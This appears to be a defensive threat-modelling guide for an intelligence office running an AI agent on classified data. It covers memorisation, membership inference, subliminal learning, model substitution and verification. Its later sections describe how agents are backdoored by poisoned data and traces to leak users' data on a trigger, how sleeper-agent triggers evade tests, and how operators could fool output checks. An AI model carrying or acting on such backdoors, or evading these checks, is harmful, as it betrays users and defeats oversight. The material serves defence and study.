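Prompt caches save the model's intermediate calculations for text that many requests share. A user who sends the same opening text and gets an unusually fast reply can infer that someone else sent it recently. The office can prevent this by giving each group of users its own cache.

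Vendors scan prompts and answers for signs of misuse, keep flagged text in safety-monitoring logs, and may have staff read it. An intelligence office's reports about weapons, attacks and smuggling routes closely resemble misuse, so the vendor may keep the most sensitive material for longest. Telemetry, the automatic stream of usage and error reports, can also include excerpts of the text that caused an error.

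The last route is training another model on the agent's own output. A year of the example agent's summaries would make a convenient training set for a cheaper model, but a developer might not realise that every summary inherits the markings of its source reports.

### How much a model can memorise

A model that correctly answers a question about a report may have stored the report or worked out the answer from general knowledge. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by defining unintended memorisation as the information a model holds about a specific dataset, beyond what it has learned about that kind of data in general.

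To measure it, they trained small models on random sequences, which contain no general pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities. One such token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. If p(x) is the probability that the trained model gives to sequence x, the number of memorised bits is:

m(x) = max(0, 704 + log₂ p(x))

A model scores zero if it has no information about the sequence and so gives it a probability of 2⁻⁷⁰⁴, and 704 bits if it could reproduce the sequence with certainty. As the researchers added sequences, the total score rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

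Suppose the office trains an adapter with 20 million parameters, about the size of a rank-8 adapter on a model with 7 billion. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the adapter could hold 72 million bits, or 9 megabytes. If each of the example agent's reports has 3,000 characters and each character adds one bit of new information, the adapter could hold the new information from 24,000 reports, or 12 days of intake.

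#### Why adapters may differ

The estimate comes from models trained from scratch, in which every weight could change. An adapter acts through a frozen network, which limits what it can express. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on adapters and found 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when they trained all of the same small model. At those rates, the office's adapter could hold 5 to 8.5 megabytes.

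How much an adapter stores also depends on which layers it is applied to. Among adapters with about 37,000 parameters each, one on the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while one on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stored 2.03. On a larger model, the MLP adapter stored more than four times as much per parameter as the attention adapter. Adapters with higher ranks also stored more per parameter.

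Other set-ups give quite different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on another family of small models and found about 0.8 bits per parameter, which would mean 2 megabytes for the office's adapter. Tan and colleagues, however, call their own figures lower bounds because the stored total was still rising when training stopped. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

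The exact estimate of a model's storage capacity hardly matters for threat modelling. The names of the 30 people in a restricted programme take up less than a kilobyte, and even the lowest estimate is thousands of times larger. Which details the model stores during training matters more.

#### Secrets under two kinds of training

Tan and colleagues tested this by planting secrets in a training set of invented personnel records. Each planted record paired a question about a user's code with a random number as the answer, so the model could answer only from what the adapter had stored. They trained the same adapter in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the answers in the training file. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model produces eight answers to each question and gets a reward for correct ones.

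Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none. The model almost never guessed a secret by chance, so GRPO had nothing to reward.

Under supervised training, the adapter retained much more of a number that was repeated. After three passes through a file in which an eight-digit number appeared once, the adapter retained 4.5 of the number's 26.4 bits, which would cut an attacker's list of candidates from about 90 million to roughly 4 million. After 16 appearances it retained 23.8 bits, leaving about six candidates. A source's name that recurs in dozens of reports is therefore at greater risk than a number that appears in one.

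Reinforcement from user feedback may be less safe than the GRPO result suggests. On arithmetic problems, which the model often answered correctly unaided, GRPO stored about a third as much information about the training examples as supervised training did. The example agent regularly writes protected facts into its summaries because they are in its context. Rewarding those summaries rewards text that contains the facts, so this case is closer to the arithmetic problems than to the planted secrets.

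### Extraction and membership inference

An attacker cannot retrieve all the information stored in a model. Extraction means getting a model to produce text from its training data, usually by giving it the start of a passage and checking whether it continues the passage correctly.

A successful continuation does not prove that the model memorised the passage. Morris and colleagues trained models on a very large dataset with duplicates removed, and found that the models completed passages from it about as often as passages that were not in it. A tester should therefore run the same test on similar reports that were not in the training data, and count only the difference in completion rates.

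Membership inference, which tries to determine only whether a given text was in the training data, is easier than extraction. In the standard test, the attacker measures how well the model predicts the text and infers that it was in the training data if the prediction is better than a chosen threshold. In some of Morris and colleagues' tests, membership inference scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while extraction recovered nothing.

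Whether a document was in a model's training data can itself be a secret. Suppose a foreign service wants to know whether the US reads one of its mail channels. It doesn't need to extract the text of its own letters, but if it obtained a copy of the tuned model and found that the letters were in the training data, it would know that the channel was compromised.

The test works best when the training set is small relative to the model. For a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers predicted scores of 0.95 after training on 19 million passages and 0.55 after 171 million. They measured 0.96 and 0.55. They conclude that commercial models have trained on too much data for the test to work on an average passage. A tuned model is probably more exposed, because an office's training set is much smaller than a vendor's.

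### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even if an office removes every secret from the agent's outputs, a model trained on them can still pick something up. Alex Cloud and colleagues found this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned them.

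#### Which conditions it needs

Cloud's team found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model. Later studies differ on how strict the conditions are.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It was weak at very low and very high adapter ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also required the same standing instructions in training and in use. In one test, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under the instructions from its training and in 12.9% with no instructions. The untrained model named it in 8.9%.

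*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find the effect when all the weights were trained, in a much smaller model. The effect also appeared between different models, but was far weaker. The table shows how many student models favoured the chosen animal more than every comparison student did, and the typical size of the effect in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among them |
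|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model is therefore the most important condition, though not a strictly necessary one. One explanation, from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher model's internal calculations in a fixed direction, which the student learns to reproduce. The direction is partly specific to each model, so it transfers poorly to others.

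Filtering for content does not reliably remove the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. In one family of small models, this preserved 40% to 92% of the effect.

#### What it means for an enclave

These experiments transferred preferences and do not show that a source's name can be passed on through a list of numbers, so memorisation is the larger threat to secrecy. But a preference can still reveal something. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh et al., 2026) found that the topic passes more reliably than the attitude. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, about as often as students of a teacher that loved cats. Similarly, a model trained on an office's cleaned-up outputs might show an unusual interest in one port,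 and that interest may be classified.

Accuracy is the more immediate concern. Amjith and colleagues cite work in which backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only on a chosen trigger, passed between models this way. If an office trains a new model on outputs from its old one, and both share the same base model, the new model could inherit a bias or backdoor, and a reviewer who reads every training example may find nothing wrong. Using a different base model for the new one would weaken the effect considerably.

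### Classifying a tuned model

A model tuned on classified data should carry at least the highest classification of that data, and so should the adapter file, backups and any intermediate copies the training software saved. This is because, as with a summary, nobody can reliably tell which source document affected which output.

In practice, a model tuned on protected data can never move to a less sensitive network, because nobody can read 20 million weights and certify that they contain no secrets, the way an official can read a document and approve its release. The model may also need a higher classification than any single source, because it combines thousands of reports.

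Tuning one model across compartments also removes the access checks between them. When the example agent looks up a report, the search service can check the user's access rights. Once the report has been used for tuning, there is no document to check, and every user of the model has access to what it learned from the report. If an office tunes one model on three restricted programmes with 30, 40 and 50 members, and only four people belong to all three, then strictly only those four may use the model. An office that wants to serve everyone should keep restricted facts in the document store and use tuning for features such as format and house style.

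One mislabelled report in the training set can put an office's agent out of use. A blog post from Canisius, a university in New York State, describes a setup in which a Top Secret model checks a Secret-level model's answers. If the checking model finds Top Secret information in an answer, the Secret model itself becomes Top Secret, and staff have to take it offline and begin sanitising the machine. The office should keep the untuned model and a list of every training document so that it can rebuild the agent.

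### Defence data in fine-tuning so far

Public evidence about training on defence data is limited. Pistillo and colleagues write that the department's data was "reportedly" used in fine-tuning and cite an Anthropic announcement about its defence work. They don't describe the data or give its classification level.

The vendors' contracts cover custom models. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all agreed in 2025 to develop military prototypes. One contract document that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit calls for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. If a vendor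 trained a model to refuse less, the natural training examples would be requests the model had wrongly refused, and a collection of those could reveal a lot about military operations.

By September 2026, staff were using versions that Vincent calls "military-tuned". *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also describes them as special. Neither description shows what data was used or whether the vendors changed any weights. A vendor can also adapt a model without government data, by giving it new standing instructions and loosening its filters.

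MIT Technology Review reported in 2026 that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder, models had until then been allowed to read classified data but not to learn from it. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, company staff would need a security clearance to access it, and a trial with unclassified data would come first. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes the article's warning that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models.

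An office that owns its data may not own or control the model weights trained on it. The department's move away from Anthropic and its plan to spread work across several vendors make this a practical concern, because each vendor may hold its own tuned models, logs and backups. Before training starts, the office and the vendor should agree who will delete these when the contract ends and how the office will check that they are gone.

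### Remedies and their limits

#### Zero-retention terms

Under a zero-retention contract, the vendor deletes prompts and answers as soon as it has served the request. If the vendor complies, this closes several routes. The office should look for exceptions covering flagged text, caches, crash reports and subcontractors. A court can also order the vendor to keep data that the contract requires it to delete. The office can check compliance only if the contract gives it audit rights. Zero retention also removes records that investigators might need, so the office has to keep its own log inside the enclave and monitor for misuse itself.

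#### One-way installation

With one-way installation, the vendor delivers the model on approved media and receives nothing back. This is the strongest control on vendor learning because the vendor cannot train on text it never receives, whatever its contract says. The office or a contractor can still tune the model inside the secure environment.

Maintenance is the weak point because engineers want to see the input that caused a fault, and failed disks go back to suppliers. To avoid exposing protected data, staff can write fault reports by hand, reproduce each fault with an invented document, and destroy disks instead of returning them. The vendor then gets less information for improving the model, so some faults will take longer to fix.

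#### Separate adapters for each compartment

An office that has to tune on restricted data can train a separate adapter for each programme on a shared, frozen base model. The harness loads the adapter that matches the user's access. If a programme closes, or staff find a wrongly labelled report in its training data, they can delete that programme's adapter without changing the others.

The separation between programmes depends on the harness loading the correct adapter every time. Some serving software merges an adapter into the base weights for speed, and deleting the adapter file afterwards leaves the running model unchanged. Loading two adapters together is acceptable for a user who belongs to both programmes, but the memory and cache from that session then belong to both programmes.

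#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The value ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a very small allowance for cases where it fails. If δ is zero, adding or removing one report can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. This limits how sure an adversary who starts at even odds can become about whether a report was in the training data.

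| ε | Largest change in probability | Highest certainty after studying the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 8 | about 3,000 times | 99.97% |

Differentially private training limits how much a model can reveal about any one record. The training software caps each record's influence on each weight update and then adds random noise. The limit holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no test of a finished model can guarantee.

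Differential privacy protects single records, but a secret often appears in many. If 40 reports mention the same source, the ε for the source is up to 40 times the ε for one report. An ε of 0.1 per report can therefore become 4 for the source, which allows the probability of a training result to change by a factor of about 55 depending on whether those reports are included. The noise also removes rare details first, and these are often what an intelligence office wants a model to learn, so differential privacy suits tuning for style better than tuning for facts. It does not protect logs, indexes or caches, and the office can trust a stated ε only if it runs the training or can inspect it.

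#### Canary records

A canary is an invented record containing a random code that exists nowhere else. The office plants canaries in data that nobody should train on, and later tests whether a model favours the codes. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed a measure for this in 2019. If a code is one of N equally likely possibilities and the model ranks it in position k:

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ k

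With a million possible codes, a code the model has never processed typically ranks near the middle and scores about 1. A code that ranks first scores about 20.

A single canary can rank high by luck, so a better test uses pairs. The office generates 200 codes, plants 100 and pairs each with one of the 100 it held back. If the model assigns a higher probability to the planted code in 70 of the 100 pairs, a result at least that strong would happen by chance about once in 25,000 tests.

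The results of Tan and colleagues suggest planting each canary code many times, because one appearance leaves only a faint trace. The surrounding text should vary, because developers often delete duplicates before training. Canaries will probably fail to detect training by reinforcement learning, as GRPO stored none of the planted secrets. The ranking also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, which some vendors do not reveal. The office has to keep canaries out of real summaries, for instance by having the harness remove them before an analyst reads the text.

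#### Unlearning

Unlearning means removing the effect of particular training data from a finished model. The only certain method is to retrain from a version that never had the data, which takes little compute for an adapter but a great deal for a frontier model. Faster methods adjust the weights until the model stops producing the material. Researchers have often recovered the text by briefly retraining the model or by rounding its weights to save memory, which suggests that these methods mostly suppress the text rather than remove it.

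Approximate unlearning may reduce accidental disclosure while an office prepares a replacement. It should not lower the model's classification.

### What could prove that no learning took place

A test can show that a model learned from protected data but cannot rule it out. A negative result may mean that there were too few canaries, that the vendor filtered them out, or that the model that learned from them is not on the market yet. Membership inference gives little help with a vendor's next large model, since Morris and colleagues predict that the standard test would do no better than guessing.

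The office can check whether the model inside the enclave has learned from protected data by comparing cryptographic hashes of its weights. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. If the office computes the hash itself on the day of installation and gets the same value six months later, this proves that the stored weights have not changed and so contain nothing from the data processed in between. The office should also hash the adapters, and keep the weights on storage that the running agent cannot write to.

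Memory, indexes, caches and logs change by design, so checking their hashes does not help. The team can instead list every place where the installation can write. They can then run a marked passage through the agent, delete it by the normal procedure and search each place for traces of it. Restarting from a clean copy at fixed intervals clears anything the list missed.

New methods can examine an adapter without its training data. The weight lens, a technique from Amjith and colleagues, lists words that the adapter's weight changes make more likely. It identified the hidden trait in nearly every student model they trained, even when the model's behaviour showed no sign of it. An office could use it to check a contractor's adapter. It has so far found broad topics such as "cat" or "purple", so a clean result does not rule out that the adapter has stored a name.

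Once text has reached a vendor's servers, no technical test can prove that the vendor kept no copy. The best evidence that a vendor has not learned from protected text is that it never received any. An office can show this through one-way installation and a checked list of everything that crossed the air gap. A reviewer can then verify that the model's weights have not changed since installation and that no text went to the vendor. The threat model should record a vendor's statement that it does not train on the office's data as a promise.

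If text has gone to a vendor, the office should keep its canary list for years and repeat the test on each new model the vendor sells. The codes are meaningless, so staff can run the test on the public version of the model once the office has cleared the codes for release.

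## Substituted and tampered models

If the weights in an enclave still match the hash that the office recorded on installation day, nobody has changed them since. But the office may have installed the wrong file that day, or the right file from a vendor whose training data contained a planted behaviour. Threat modellers should therefore consider separately whether the office is running the model it approved and whether that model was sound. Cryptographic checks can come close to settling the first question, but no known method settles the second.

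### From training to the enclave

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) defines the AI supply chain as everything needed to build, deploy and operate a system, from training data and weights to hardware and update channels. This is the engineering sense, not the legal "supply chain risk" label that officials can put on a company. Allied cyber agencies divide the supply chain into five groups in NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026): data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. A team needs a finer division for the example agent.

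| Stage | Who can change it | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who can publish text that the vendor collects | Plant a behaviour that appears only on a trigger |
| Base weights | The vendor's staff, an intruder, or whoever hosts the download | Replace the model or edit it directly |
| Fine-tuning | Whoever prepares the examples | Teach a harmful tool call along with a useful skill |
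| Compression | Whoever fits the model to cheaper hardware | Lower accuracy in ways that earlier tests never measured |
| Serving stack | The cloud operator and the makers of its software | Load a different file, change settings or copy the context |
| Router | The platform operator | Send some requests to another model |
| System prompt | The vendor, the operator and administrators | Change the agent's priorities in every task |
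| Tools and connectors | Their makers, and the makers of every package they load | Return false results or copy data |

Compression usually means quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at four. The compressed model gives slightly different answers, and testers who evaluated the original have not evaluated the compressed one.

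A hash of the weights does not reveal changes to the router, the system prompt or the tools, because those changes leave the weights untouched. The router is software that picks a model for each request. It may send easy questions to a small model, or use a fallback when the main one is busy. The system prompt holds the agent's standing instructions.

Such changes have already caused trouble in services open to the public. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt. The company and one of its founders blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

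### Swapped, updated, cheaper and backdoored models

An office can end up with the wrong model in four ways, and they call for different checks.

| Case | What the office receives | Usual cause | Does a hash of the weights reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | A different model under the approved name | Fraud, sabotage or a mix-up | Yes |
| Silently updated | A newer version under the same name | Routine maintenance by the vendor | Yes |
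| Cheaper variant | A compressed or smaller version | Cost saving or heavy demand | Yes |
| Backdoored | A model with a hidden behaviour | Poisoned data or an insider | Only if someone added it after approval |

The clearest evidence of model substitution comes from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests) at three resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. Google's own service for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, while the resellers' versions scored about 37%. Zhang and colleagues treat a low score as proof only that a model differs from the official one, and a fingerprint that matches another model as support for substitution but not proof.

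Established companies also serve altered models, so a defence office that avoids anonymous resellers could still receive one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared Meta's published Llama weights with the versions that nine commercial providers were selling in summer 2024. The outputs of 11 of 31 endpoints differed from those of the published weights. Possible explanations include compression, watermarking, extra training and mistakes in the serving software.

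Silent updates are common too. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the next-token probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Microsoft's Azure had two changes across four endpoints, while OpenAI had none across 19. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and two others did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or serving software, so some of these changes may have been harmless.

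One-way installation prevents silent updates, because nothing arrives unless the office carries it in. An enclave that rents its model from a cloud operator has less protection, and needs a contract that bars the operator from introducing new versions without giving notice and time to retest. Refusing every update is also risky, because newer models resist prompt injection better than older ones.

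### Checking that the model is the approved one

#### Hashes and signatures

A digital signature shows who issued a file, which a hash alone does not. The vendor signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Executive Gov (2025) reports that guidance led by the US National Security Agency recommends using signatures to authenticate trusted revisions and keeping records of where data came from.

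For the example agent, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The vendor signs a manifest, a list of every file in the release with its hash. It covers the weights, adapters, settings and serving software.
2. A courier brings the release on approved media. The office gets the vendor's public key by another route, so that someone who swaps the disk cannot also swap the key.
3. The office checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the files that its testers evaluated.
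4. The office adds its system prompt, routing rules and tool descriptions to the manifest and signs the whole list.
5. The serving software recomputes the hashes at each start and refuses to run if any differ.

An office needs to compare a model's files with the ones it tested even when the vendor's signature is valid. A vendor signs many models, including old versions with known flaws, and any of them would pass the signature check. The vendor's signature also doesn't record the office's approval, so the office needs its own signature for that.

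A valid signature doesn't rule out tampering, because someone could steal the signing key or an insider could sign an altered release. A check on stored files can also miss a model swapped in memory, because an administrator who controls the serving software could hash one file and load another.

#### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components, so that an office can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on what an SBOM for AI should contain in addition to the ordinary software entries. According to OffSeq's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance*, the list has seven parts: information about the list itself, models, datasets, infrastructure, security controls, system properties and performance measures. In July the US and its partners updated the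 ordinary entries in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

The G7 guidance is voluntary, as Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) points out, so an office that wants a bill of materials has to require it in the contract. The bill is only the supplier's own account, and the office cannot tell from it whether anything has been left out. It can still identify a model's base model and datasets, which helps if researchers later find that one of those datasets was poisoned.

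#### Hardware attestation

If a cloud operator runs the servers, the office cannot hash the files itself, but attestation lets the hardware report what is running. Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory that the server's administrators cannot read or change.

1. At start-up, the processor hashes the software that it loads into the protected area, and that software hashes the weights.
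2. The processor signs the results with a key that its manufacturer built into the chip. It includes a random number from the office, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The office checks the signature and compares the hashes with its approved manifest.
4. The harness opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, so the operator cannot redirect requests to another model.

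*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) rates this as the most robust option against substitution in software. It works only if the vendor makes the correct hashes available, and commercial vendors rarely do. The office also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the data centre.

Cryptographic proof is an alternative that needs no special hardware. The operator proves mathematically that a particular answer came from a particular set of weights. Chauvin and colleagues cite a system that takes several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, far too slow for 2,000 reports a day. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes an audit based on such proofs that aims to keep the overhead low and the vendor's weights confidential. An office could use such a method to check a small random sample of answers.

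#### Statistical tests of outputs

Without hashes or attestation, the office can still compare answers. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so two answers from the same model may differ. Gao and colleagues therefore compare whole sets of answers. They collect answers p from a trusted copy and answers q from the service, and define k as the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt agree. The distance between the two sets is:

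D = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here E means the average over many pairs, and p′ and q′ are other answers from the same sources. If both sources run the same model, answers agree across the two sets as often as within each set, so D is close to zero. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time, and an audit cost less than a dollar.

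*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that requires even less of the model. It uses five simple questions, each asked 50 times, that call for a choice from a fixed set of letters, numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, and this pattern works as a fingerprint. The researchers tried all 240 possible swaps among 16 models. For the four models they studied most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after a one-off collection of 5,000 reference answers.

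Other tests are designed to run continuously. The hourly check that Chauvin and colleagues used would cost about 14 cents a year for one endpoint, and in laboratory tests it detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. It was less sensitive to adapters, which alter a model much less. It also requires token probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they reached on a large public gateway returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids that requirement by finding prompts for which a small change to the model noticeably shifts the answers.

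In an enclave, these tests can raise false alarms because a new system prompt or setting can change the answers while the model stays the same. Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes of this kind caused some models to fail. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and the office should rebuild its reference answers whenever it deliberately changes the configuration.

Tests that identify a model by its answers work only if the operator treats test prompts like any others. A dishonest operator could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the approved model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that no software-only method reliably catches a determined adversary. Staff can make evasion harder by hiding test prompts among real tasks and changing them often.

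#### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a substitute gives a different answer from the approved model on a share d of prompts. The chance that n randomly chosen prompts reveal at least one difference is:

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If the substitute answers 10% of prompts differently, the office has a 99% chance of detecting it with 44 prompts, since 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01. If a router sends only a tenth of requests to the substitute, only 1% of prompts get a different answer, and the office needs 459 prompts for the same chance.

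This calculation holds only if the approved model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Even with random word choice switched off, servers that process many requests together can produce small variations. If the approved model differed from its stored answers on 1% of prompts, a rule that allowed no differences would wrongly reject it in 36% of 44-prompt tests. The office could instead use 150 prompts and reject the model if six or more answers differ. That would catch the substitute 99.8% of the time and wrongly reject the approved model less than 0.5% of the time.

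A backdoored model whose answers change only in response to a trigger passes the same test unless one of the prompts contains that trigger. Without the trigger, d is zero, and 44,000 prompts would be no more likely to expose the backdoor than 44. If the backdoor was already present when the office approved the model, the hashes match, the attestation is valid and the stored answers came from the backdoored model.

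### How a backdoor gets into a model

#### Poisoned documents in general training data

Developers train large models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested many researchers' assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that text, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and up to 260 billion tokens of data. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

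The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

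A foreign service could publish 250 web pages with little effort, but it would still have to get them past the vendor's filters. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour that a user would quickly report. Frontier models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, and nobody has published a similar experiment at that scale. Even so, a vendor cannot argue that its model is safe just because its training set is large.

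#### "Malice in Agentland"

A backdoor can make an agent misuse its tools as well as corrupt its text. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) covers three threat models. The researchers tried to make agents send users' private information to an attacker's server whenever a trigger appeared. They used two sets of tasks, one in web browsing and one in customer service with software tools. The agents learned from traces, which are step-by-step records of completed tasks.

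| Threat model | What the attacker does | Tool tasks: how often the attack worked | Web tasks: how often the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct data poisoning | Supplies traces that contain the trigger and the harmful action | 97.1% with 100 poisoned traces (2.5%) | 99.1% with 454 poisoned samples (1%) |
| Backdoored base model | Publishes a poisoned model, which the developer then tunes on clean data | Above 90% after tuning | 100% after tuning |
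| Environment poisoning | Plants instructions in a page or tool that a "teacher" agent uses while it records traces | 100% with 200 poisoned traces (5%) | 91.7% with 1,242 poisoned samples (2.3%) |

Direct poisoning had a sharp threshold. On the tool tasks, 40 poisoned traces had no effect, 80 made the attack work 1% of the time, and 100 made it work almost every time. The poisoned agents completed ordinary tasks about as well as cleanly trained ones, so a performance test would not have exposed them.

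Environment poisoning is the most relevant to an enclave because the attacker needs no access to the training set. Suppose the office saves the example agent's completed tasks to train a cheaper successor. If a planted sentence in a shipping notice once led the agent to send an improper message, training on that record teaches the successor to do the same. In the experiment, the planted text alone fooled an agent on the tool tasks 17% of the time, rising to 100% after the agent was trained on the poisoned traces. Before training a model on its own records, the office should discard any in which a tool call departed from the task's approved plan.

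The defences that Boisvert and colleagues tested did badly:

- **Screening the training data.** Four guardrail models, which are AI filters for harmful content, caught at most 7.8% of the directly poisoned samples. One also flagged 51.8% of clean customer service traces, because they contained addresses and card numbers. The best result was 69.3% of the environment-poisoned web samples, which left more than 370, and 225 had been enough to give the attack some success.
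- **Filtering at run time.** With either of two guardrails watching, environment poisoning still worked at least 84% of the time.
- **Inspecting the weights.** One detector flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tool tasks and all harmless web tasks.
- **Further training.** Reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised the success rate on ordinary work from 35.4% to about 45%. The attack still worked more than 99% of the time, because nothing in the reward penalised it.

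The evidence on whether clean training removes a backdoor is mixed, so an office should not count its own fine-tuning as a control. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. The backdoors in the base models that Boisvert and colleagues tuned lasted, possibly because poisoned samples made up 25% or 50% of the training data. But the model in the reinforcement learning test had only 5% poisoned data.

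### Searching for an unknown trigger

A trigger can take forms other than an odd string of characters. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes "sleeper agents" that pass safety tests and change their behaviour when the system prompt gives a certain year. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was split across a conversation, and other work in which fine-tuning itself set off the behaviour. An office's harmless fine-tuning could therefore activate behaviour that tests of the original model had missed.

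A classification marking would make a good trigger for a backdoor in the example agent, because it appears at the top of every real report and hardly ever in a vendor's tests. Testers should therefore repeat their main tests inside the enclave with realistic markings, dates, unit names and file paths. They may not need to find the exact trigger, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted one could also set off a backdoor.

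Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. For six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all cases. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

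The scanner works by getting the model to repeat poisoned examples it has memorised. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own, and proposed a different method. They train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to match the suspect's normal behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. The testers then run both models on a wide range of new prompts and examine the prompts where the models' internal activity differs most.

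One of their test backdoors, which resembles a threat to government users, slanted the model's answers only when a prompt both claimed a federal affiliation and asked for a policy position. Prompts with this trigger scored 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that nearly matched it scored 3.7, so a tester could have noticed the subject without guessing the exact combination. Prompts that triggered a cruder backdoor scored above 200. The experiments used fairly small models. The researchers also deliberately included a few trigger-related subjects in the prompt set, and a tester whose prompts didn't touch on the right subject would probably find nothing.

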